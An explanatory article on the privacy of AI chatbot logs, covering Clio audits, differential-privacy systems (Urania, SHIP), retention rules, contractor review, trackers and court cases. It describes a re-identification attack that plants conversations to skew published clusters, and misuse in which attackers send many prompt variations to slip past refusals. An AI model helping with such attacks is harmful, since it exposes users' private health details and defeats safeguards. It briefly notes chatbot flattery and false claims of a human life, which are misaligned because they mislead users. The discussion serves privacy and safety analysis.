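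Whether the auditor was wrong depends on who is reading. A stranger cannot identify a 34-year-old woman with a fever and a stiff neck, but a colleague who knows why she missed work may be able to. In its threat model, which sets out the attacks the system should withstand, Anthropic counts learning that an identifiable person has a serious illness as a harm, but assumes that an attacker has only information a member of the public could reasonably obtain. Annamalai and colleagues also allow for details that come from a friend.

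### The Imperial College audit

In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of a different test. It had given the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London the clusters from the three outside studies, the threat model and $1,000 in Claude credits. The testers had two weeks to identify a user or violate the threat model in some other way, and could use public records, the web and the best available AI models.

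The threat model sets a fairly demanding standard because it covers harm to small groups and organisations as well as to individuals, and because an attack can succeed without narrowing a cluster to one person. Narrowing a cluster about swimming to 20 people is a minor concern, but doing the same for people who want advice on ending a relationship is much more serious.

The testers did not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic does not consider this a violation, since many unrelated people use the project. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to make descriptions less likely to repeat such phrases.

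This is good evidence that an outsider would struggle to identify anybody from those clusters. It is much weaker evidence about planted conversations, because the testers received the clusters after the analysis had finished and could not plant any.

### Whether planting conversations is practical

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an outsider would not know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. Enough of the planted conversations would have to end up in a random sample of a very large volume of traffic and then form a tight cluster. The result would also have to get past automated checks and a human reviewer. Anthropic does not report testing these obstacles.

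Random sampling is probably the strongest of these protections. Suppose a study draws 250,000 conversations from 100 million. Each conversation has a one in 400 chance of being sampled, and an attacker cannot raise the chance for a victim's conversation by planting more of their own. If the attack worked 2% of the time when the victim's conversation was sampled, it would succeed about once in 20,000 attempts overall. Someone who discussed the same illness in many conversations would be at greater risk.

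Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside access changes who the attacker might be. A researcher in the programme, or an acquaintance of one, could know a study's design in advance and have a reason to plant conversations. Anthropic's threat model covers a malicious researcher who tries to misuse the questions and, separately, an outsider who plants conversations without knowing the questions, but not an attacker who can do both.

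They also argue that planting huge numbers of conversations is less far-fetched than Anthropic suggests, and cite the company's own reports of large-scale abuse. More generally, they think an audit should assume a stronger attacker than the one who seems most likely today. When they reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access to the system. They doubt these measures will be enough.

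Anthropic has the better case about the risk from an outsider who targets one known person, mainly because Clio analyzes only a sample of conversations. But Clio's layers don't guarantee that one user's conversation cannot affect what Anthropic publishes, so Annamalai and colleagues are more convincing about the design. A future audit could settle much of the disagreement about practical risk by letting testers plant conversations about invented patients before a study begins.

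### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers such a guarantee by limiting how much any one conversation can change the probability of a published result, whatever else a reader knows. Suppose a provider reports that 120 conversations concerned antidepressants, and a second report that leaves out only the island vet's conversation gives 119. Anyone who compares the two learns that the vet asked about antidepressants. If the provider adds a small random number to each count, a difference of one no longer proves that the vet did.

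The formal definition compares two sets of conversations, *x* and *x′*, that are the same except that one of them contains an additional conversation. An analysis *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *E*:

Pr[*M*(*x*) is in *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) is in *E*] + δ

"Pr" means probability, and e is about 2.718. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities may differ, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. The term δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases that break the limit, and the simplest methods set it to zero.

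If ε is 1, any result is at most about 2.7 times as likely with the vet's conversation in the data as without it. This factor limits the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly evidence should change someone's belief. If a neighbour thinks there is a 10% chance that the vet's conversation is in the data, the published results can raise that to at most 23%. The maximum is 94% if ε is 5, and above 99.9% if ε is 10. These are worst cases, and the actual leak may be much smaller, but a large ε guarantees very little privacy.

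To protect a count, the provider usually adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which makes small errors common and large ones rare. The noise has to be large enough to hide the most that one person could contribute:

standard deviation of the noise = √2 × (most conversations per person) / ε

With a true count of 120 and ε at 1, this gives:

| Most conversations one user can add | Standard deviation of the noise | Range for 95% of published counts |
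|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 117 to 123 |
| 10 | 14 | 90 to 150 |
| 50 | 71 | Below zero to 270 |

If each user can add only one conversation to a count, the noise needed to hide any one user barely changes the published figure. Hiding a user with 50 conversations takes much more noise, enough to make a small count useless. The noise does not grow with the count, however, so a standard deviation of 71 would hardly matter for a total of 120,000.

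A provider can reduce the noise by using only one conversation from each user, which discards most of what heavy users do. It can also protect each conversation instead of each person, which is a weaker guarantee. The limit on what readers can learn about someone with 50 conversations is then 50 times as loose, so ε is effectively 50 instead of 1. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that a user with several conversations can affect how the clusters form and the statistics for several of them, in addition to counts.

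Each new publication also weakens the protection. If a provider published the same count 100 times with fresh noise, a reader could average the results and recover the true number almost exactly. The ε values of successive results therefore add up, and a provider has to decide how much of the total to allot to each question.

### Urania

Differential privacy adds noise, which is easy to do with a number but harder with the sentences Clio publishes. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google Research that applies differential privacy to sentences like these. The model that writes the published text is never given a conversation.

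It describes and clusters conversations much as Clio does, but adds noise when it finds the cluster centres. It then adds noise to each cluster's size and drops the clusters that appear too small.

For each remaining cluster, a language model reads a sample of the conversations and assigns each one up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The vet's conversation might get "medicine", "food" and "safety". The limit of five caps how much any conversation can affect the totals. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise, and keeps the most common ones. Another model then writes the summary from those keywords alone. Because the keywords satisfy differential privacy, anything a model writes from them does too, so privacy doesn't depend on the model recognising private information.

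The noise sometimes makes an empty cluster look large enough to publish. Urania gives such a cluster random keywords, so a few of the published summaries may describe conversations that never took place.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on a public collection of chats. They measured how many of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries:

| Total ε over all steps | Topics that Urania kept |
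|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| About 17 | 72% |
| About 14 | 46% |
| About 8 | 27% |
| About 5 | 8% |

The loss is severe, especially since an ε of 5 is still a weak guarantee. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest protection to 300 at the strongest. From the weakest setting to the next weakest, Urania lost 11% of its clusters but 36% of its topics, so some kinds of conversation probably disappear much sooner than others, though Liu and colleagues could not tell which.

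A language model chose Urania's summaries over the simplified Clio's 62% to 70% of the time, but both systems scored poorly when the model rated each summary separately, averaging below 1.4 out of 5.

Even weak formal protection made planted conversations less effective. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania with ε set to 25. With Claude models, 48% of the attacker's confident answers were right, compared with 100% against their copy of Clio. The noise had put unrelated diseases in some summaries, so the attacker could no longer tell which answers to trust. At an ε of 50, 65% were right. Peter Kairouz of Google Research co-wrote both the Urania paper and the attack paper, so the comparison is not fully independent.

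Urania's privacy guarantee applies to each conversation rather than to each user, so a person who discusses the same illness every week gets much less protection than the stated ε suggests.

### SHIP

Urania is meant to describe everything in the data, including topics nobody thought to ask about. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, October 2026) presents a system that requires analysts to write down their questions first. For example, an analyst might ask which symptoms people mention and which tests the chatbot suggests for each.

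A model turns the questions into columns of a table, here "symptom" and "suggested test". For each column, SHIP then proposes categories from the conversations, adds noise to their counts, and keeps those that are common enough. A second model adds categories that seem to be missing, using general knowledge and not the private conversations. SHIP repeats this within each category, so "pain" might contain "headache", which might contain "migraine".

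Finally, SHIP creates a table of artificial conversations, none of which represents a real one. The combinations occur about as often as in the real data, apart from the noise. If many people with headaches receive advice about eye tests, the artificial table should show that too. Analysts can query the table as often as they like without further weakening the privacy protection.

Chen and colleagues had an AI agent answer factual questions about WildChat using only what each system had published:

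| System | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIP | 63% | 53% | 59% |
| Best alternative | 45% | 46% | 45% |
| Urania | 6% | 7% | 7% |

SHIP did best under the strongest privacy protection, so noise was probably not the main problem. The choice of categories or chance differences between runs may have mattered more.

The test suits SHIP better than Urania. SHIP was given the kinds of question in advance, while Urania's short summaries are meant for exploring unfamiliar data. The reference answers also came from categories with three levels, like SHIP's own, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge may have helped it. A fairer conclusion is that differential privacy can degrade results much less when analysts know what they want to measure.

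SHIP had trouble with long sequences of topics. If a conversation moves from medicine to train times to a birthday poem and then to tax, few others cover the same topics in the same order, so the sequence is too rare to be detected through the noise even though each topic is common. As a result, SHIP made conversations look shorter and simpler than they were. Like Urania, it protects individual conversations, not a user's whole history.

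### Losing sight of rare uses

All these methods protect people by hiding unusual conversations, which are sometimes the most important ones. Suppose 30 people describe the same unexpected side effect of a new medicine. A minimum of 25 users per cluster would let an analyst see this cluster, but a minimum of 50 would not. Anthropic's plan to raise its minimums will protect individuals better but hide more groups of this size.

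Differential privacy can still let an analyst detect this group of 30 people. If each person adds one conversation and ε is 1, the noisy count would usually be between 27 and 33. But the analyst would see that count only if someone had thought to ask about the side effect or if the noisy clustering had kept those conversations together. Urania's results suggest that the clustering would often fail to keep them together.

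One person with a dangerous plan is harder to detect, because differential privacy is designed to hide any single conversation. Suppose a safety team uses the published results to trigger an alarm, and wants it to go off 90% of the time when a dangerous conversation is in the data. With ε at 1, the definition of differential privacy implies that the alarm must also go off at least 33% of the time when that conversation is absent (0.90 / 2.718). Better software cannot lower this minimum. Raising ε to 5 would allow a false alarm rate as low as 0.6%, but it would also weaken the protection for everyone else's conversations.

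Clio has a similar limitation, even though it offers no formal privacy guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues note that its privacy measures can hide important clusters, including discussions of some public figures and organisations. Anthropic therefore drops the minimum group sizes and the final audit when it runs Clio for enforcement, so the island vet's conversation could end up in a cluster of its own.

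## Rules on keeping, reading and disclosing conversations

Noise and minimum group sizes protect people in the results a provider publishes, but the provider still holds the conversations. The island vet's question about antidepressants, for example, stays on a server, linked to an account and an email address. The law and the provider's policies and contracts determine what else the provider may collect, how long it keeps the message, who may read the message, and which outsiders can obtain it.

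### What a provider may collect

Chatbot makers collect much more than the text of a chat. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists the model's thinking steps, the apps installed on a phone and, with the user's permission, contacts and call and message logs. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, compared Anthropic's policy of 8 July 2026 with the previous version. The new policy covers answers given in Anthropic's research interviews, as well as identity documents and face scans from people who verify their age or identity. Whatever Claude retrieves from a connected service also becomes part of the user's input, so a log can contain emails from people who have never used Claude.

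In Europe, the GDPR limits what a company can do with such data, whatever its policy allows. Under purpose limitation, a provider must specify its purposes when it collects data and may not later use the data for an incompatible one. Statistics and scientific research count as compatible if the provider adds suitable safeguards. Data minimisation means that the provider may use only the data each purpose requires. For example, it doesn't need the vet's email address to count questions about medicines.

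Each use also needs a legal basis. Google relies on its contract with the user to answer prompts and on consent for features such as voice recognition. To improve its models, measure how people use Gemini and catch abuse, it relies on "legitimate interests". This basis allows a company to use data without consent unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh its own. The company judges this first, but users can object and a regulator or court can overrule it. Anthropic's July policy lists "vital interests", which generally means protecting someone's life, among its grounds for using data to investigate abuse.

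A company may use health data only under a narrow exception, such as explicit consent, and legitimate interests are not enough. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data, even though the customer may be buying for someone else. If the same reasoning applies to chatbots, a question about taking antidepressants with grapefruit juice is health data, no matter who will take the tablets. A provider would struggle to separate such messages from the rest without first analysing every message.

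The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, which gives providers a strong reason to argue that their data are anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published draft guidelines on anonymisation in 2026. Anthropic uses their three tests to assess the clusters it releases to researchers:

| Test | Data pass if | How data about the vet could fail |
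|---|---|---|
| Isolation | No combination of details is unique to one person | They mention a vet on a particular island, which has only one |
| Linkage | Nobody can match them to information about the same person held elsewhere | A public register lists the island's vet by name |
| Inference | They support no specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual | They show that every vet in a small region asked about antidepressants |

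AOL's search records would have failed the first test because the searches under each number still came from one person. A single national count of questions about medicines would normally pass all three. Cases between these are harder to judge. A provider's own assessment does not bind a regulator, and the guidelines could change before the Board adopts a final version.

### How long conversations last

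OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* set out the periods for ChatGPT. For business customers, the relevant documents include Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). The main rules, as of late 2026, are these:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
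| Ordinary consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Longer retention | No fixed limit for chats already separated from the account, or needed for security or legal reasons | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training; 2 years for flagged chats and 7 for their safety scores | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen |
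| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | Not used for training; no separate period stated | 72 hours |
| Contracts under which nothing is kept | For approved API customers, with exceptions | By agreement, but not for the most capable models | For some business customers of Google Cloud |

Deleting a chat does not always delete every copy. If a reviewer at Google has already seen it, the company can keep it for up to three years, disconnected from the account. Rating an answer can also extend how long a company keeps a chat. Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback for five years, and its policy allows it to store the whole conversation, so a record of a rated chat may remain after the user deletes it.

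Under the policy that ConductAtlas captured, even when a user has switched off training, Anthropic still uses chats for model improvement if its systems flag them for safety review or the user reports them.

"Zero retention" contracts also have exceptions. OpenAI still scans uploaded images for sexual abuse of children and keeps suspected cases for manual review. Some features, such as stored files, are not covered. The company can also withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers, with written notice, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

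Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has gone further, keeping prompts and answers from all its "Mythos-class" models, its most capable, for 30 days even when the customer has a zero-retention agreement. Like OpenAI, Anthropic wants to catch misuse that shows up only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work, and each could look like an isolated oddity. By default, no employee can read these records. If the safety systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

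This sensibly limits who reads the data, but it changes what customers can buy. A law firm that promised clients no outside company would store their documents must now break that promise, renegotiate it or use a weaker model. And 30 days of records may still not be enough to detect an attacker who works slowly.

### Where the law requires logs

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically. The provider and the organisation that uses the system must each keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

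These duties apply to systems for listed purposes, such as choosing job applicants, marking exams or assessing whether a person can repay a loan, and to AI that is a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. They do not cover chatbots in general, though a general model may come under them when somebody builds it into a recruitment tool. The Act requires records of events that help trace what a system did, which are not the same as full transcripts of every conversation.

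None of these duties applies yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An employer that uses a recruitment tool under a zero-retention contract will then have to ensure the required logs are kept elsewhere, most likely on its own servers. The GDPR will still limit what the logs contain and how the employer uses them.

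### Project Lily

On 14 September 2026 the news site 404 Media revealed that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations under the name Project Lily. According to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), the contractors rate and criticise the chatbot's replies, and sometimes see whole conversations. They look for flattery, condescension, stock phrases and replies in which ChatGPT pretends to have a human life, such as "as a chef, I like to...". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) adds that the contractors earn more than $50 an hour and are separate from the teams that review threats and self-harm.

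The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI uses a program called Privacy Filter to remove personal details first. OpenAI acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's own description of the filter says it can miss unusual identifiers and remove too little when there is little context. Reviewers can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes past uses and where the person may live. That summary is probably a greater risk than any one chat because it combines the small facts that make a person unique.

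OpenAI's researchers promised not to read users' messages in their study of how people use ChatGPT. The promise covered only that study, but a user who read about it could easily have concluded that nobody at OpenAI reads chats.

404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their conversations. The company did not answer before publication but later pointed to a help page. Tech Times UK reports that OpenAI's policy allows a limited number of authorised staff and "trusted service providers" to access content, including to improve its models. Users can opt out of having their chats used to improve the models. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review, for users who have turned on the relevant setting. Google asks users not to enter confidential information that they "wouldn’t want a reviewer to see".

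Under the GDPR, a company must tell people in clear and plain language who will receive their data, or at least what kinds of recipient will. OpenAI can argue that "trusted service providers" meets this requirement. Its critics can reply that few people would take the phrase to mean that a stranger may read their whole conversation. OpenAI has little to gain from arguing that the contractors cannot identify anyone. In September 2025 the Court of Justice considered a similar argument in a case about an EU banking agency that had passed people's comments to a consultancy under code numbers. It held that the duty to inform applies when an organisation collects the data, whether or not the recipient can work out who wrote the comments.

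Two ChatGPT users have since filed a proposed class action in the United States, alleging that OpenAI misled them about the privacy of their conversations. They say that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The case will probably depend largely on what a reasonable user would have understood from OpenAI's policy and settings.

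### Trackers on chatbot websites

Other companies can receive parts of a conversation while the user is still typing. Many chatbot websites contain trackers, small programs from companies such as Google and Meta that measure visits and the success of advertisements. Trackers can send these companies the title of the page, which on a chatbot's site is often a summary of the user's question, such as a request for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood.

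Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, tested 42 chatbot platforms in May 2026. They opened accounts, asked the same questions on each general platform and recorded what the browser sent out:

| | General chatbots | Health, legal and education chatbots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms tested | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| Sent conversation titles to trackers | 13 | 8 | 21 |
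| Sent prompts word for word | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Sent a title or prompt and the user's email address to the same company | 8 | 7 | 15 |

Some platforms hashed the email address before sending it. This offers little protection from a company that already knows the address, since it can compute the same hash and compare the two. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the title and the email address to Meta and ByteDance in the same request.

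The test shows what these websites transmitted but not what the recipients did with the data. The researchers ran few sessions per platform, all from the eastern United States, and accepted any cookies the sites offered. Users who refuse cookies may expose less, and mobile apps may behave differently. Websites can also change their tracking: ChatGPT sent titles to Meta during the first part of the study but had removed the trackers by the time the second part began.

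In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" once into each of 20 popular chatbots and found that 17 shared some information with at least one outside company. Fifteen shared the conversation's web address or identification number, which usually doesn't reveal the subject. Three (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable text from both the prompt and the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets a website's owner replay what visitors did.

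Unlike Bekos and colleagues, Jazlan and colleagues did not see ChatGPT send words from the prompt to an outside company. The difference may come from the method. Some chat titles appear only after the first answer and reach a tracker when the user moves to another chat, so a test with a single prompt would miss them. Jazlan and colleagues also found that private modes greatly reduced tracking on the chatbots that offered them.

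On 13 May 2026, a California woman sued OpenAI over trackers in ChatGPT that allegedly sent users' queries and identifiers to Meta and Google without their consent, PPC Land (2026) reported. In July, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the user had consented to the alleged disclosures by accepting its privacy policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026). If courts accept that argument, a sentence in a privacy policy could permit disclosures that most users would not expect.

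### The New York Times case

A court order in a lawsuit can override a provider's promise to delete conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar claims. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users deleted themselves. The publishers feared that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be especially likely to delete the evidence.

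The order did not cover Enterprise customers or API customers with zero retention. For most other users, it suspended the usual deletion within 30 days. OpenAI told these users that the order did not affect whether the company trained on their chats. Its deletion policy had always contained an exception for legal requirements. The duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep those it had already set aside.

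The publishers also asked to examine 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million. OpenAI later objected to handing over the whole sample, arguing that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case, and proposed to search it for relevant ones instead. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld that order on 5 January 2026.

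The publishers had a good statistical reason to want irrelevant chats. To estimate how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles, they need to know how many conversations contain no such text, but a count would tell them this without the text of those chats. A keyword search might also miss copied passages, but an independent expert could have checked the search on a small random sample, which would have exposed far fewer people.

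Court rules restrict who may see the chats and what they may do with them, but removing names would not disguise the island vet. The sample also includes chats from more people than it may seem to. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI drew it from 20 billion conversations, so that each had a one in 1,000 chance of selection. Someone with 1,000 conversations would have a 63% chance of having at least one in the sample.

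### Chats as evidence

Individual chats also turn up in court. The Washington Post found them in 12 public cases over two years, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). The true number is probably higher, because much of the evidence police and lawyers collect never becomes public. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to authorities in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. That figure excludes chats that police find by searching a suspect's phone.

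Darren Zhou, a ChatGPT user in Florida, repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend, and OpenAI contacted the FBI. Local police then identified the woman and found that Zhou had sent her anonymous messages, which mattered because they showed conduct outside the chatbot. Police treated the chats as evidence that the threats were credible. Zhou pleaded guilty to stalking and making electronic threats in August 2026 and received eight years' probation.

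Chats can also be evidence of how a defendant prepared for trial. Bradley Heppner, a businessman charged with fraud in New York, used Claude to write documents about his case and later gave them to his lawyers. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could see the documents. He found that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data.

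Lawyers in civil cases also ask for chats. In a suit against four social media companies, defence lawyers obtained and read a teenager's ChatGPT history, including a message about what his father had said he might receive in a settlement. The teenager's lawyer said the chats did not affect the outcome.

### Whether chats should be privileged

Legal privilege prevents courts from forcing people to reveal certain conversations, such as those between a client and a lawyer. OpenAI's Sam Altman thinks sensitive chats need similar protection. In July 2025 he called it "very screwed up" that a lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce such chats, according to *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT* (Smith, 2025).

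Supporters can point out that people already use chatbots as they would a doctor, therapist or lawyer, often because they cannot afford one. Society protects conversations with professionals so that people will speak frankly and get help, and a frightened teenager benefits from speaking frankly whether to a professional or a chatbot. Mike Morgan, a lawyer whose firm represented the teenager in the social media case, said that a 15-year-old may tell a chatbot things "he may not say to a therapist, a parent, or a friend". Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, more than emails or social media posts.

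Sensitivity alone is a weak argument for making chatbot conversations privileged, however, because courts regularly order people to produce sensitive emails and diaries. Privilege protects particular relationships, such as those with lawyers and therapists, who are trained, owe duties to their clients and can lose their licences for betraying a confidence. Chatbots are not licensed. A broad privilege would also hide useful evidence, including evidence against the provider. Families who sue OpenAI over a relative's death often need the relative's chats to show what ChatGPT said. Privilege normally belongs to the client, so a well-drafted law would let the user's family waive it, but a law that let the company invoke it could shield the company from those suits.

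Existing privileges also have limits. US federal courts recognise a privilege for psychotherapists but no general one for doctors, and a client's request for a lawyer's help with a future crime is not protected. With similar exceptions, a chatbot privilege might not have protected Zhou's threats, which weakens the objection that it would shelter violent people. But someone would have to read a chat to decide whether an exception applied.

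The hardest problem for supporters of a privilege is that it depends on confidentiality. They will struggle to argue that a conversation is as private as a talk with a lawyer when contractors may read it, a tracker may report its title and the provider may train on it. A privilege would not stop any of this, because it only limits what a court can demand. A provider that wanted the protection would have to stop using its logs for some purposes, and might have to search them less for misuse.

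Narrower rules would avoid much of this conflict. Legislators could require police to get a warrant before obtaining chats from a provider, and let civil litigants see only conversations that bear directly on their case. Chats in which people seek medical or legal advice could have stronger protection, though a program would often have to scan conversations to identify them.
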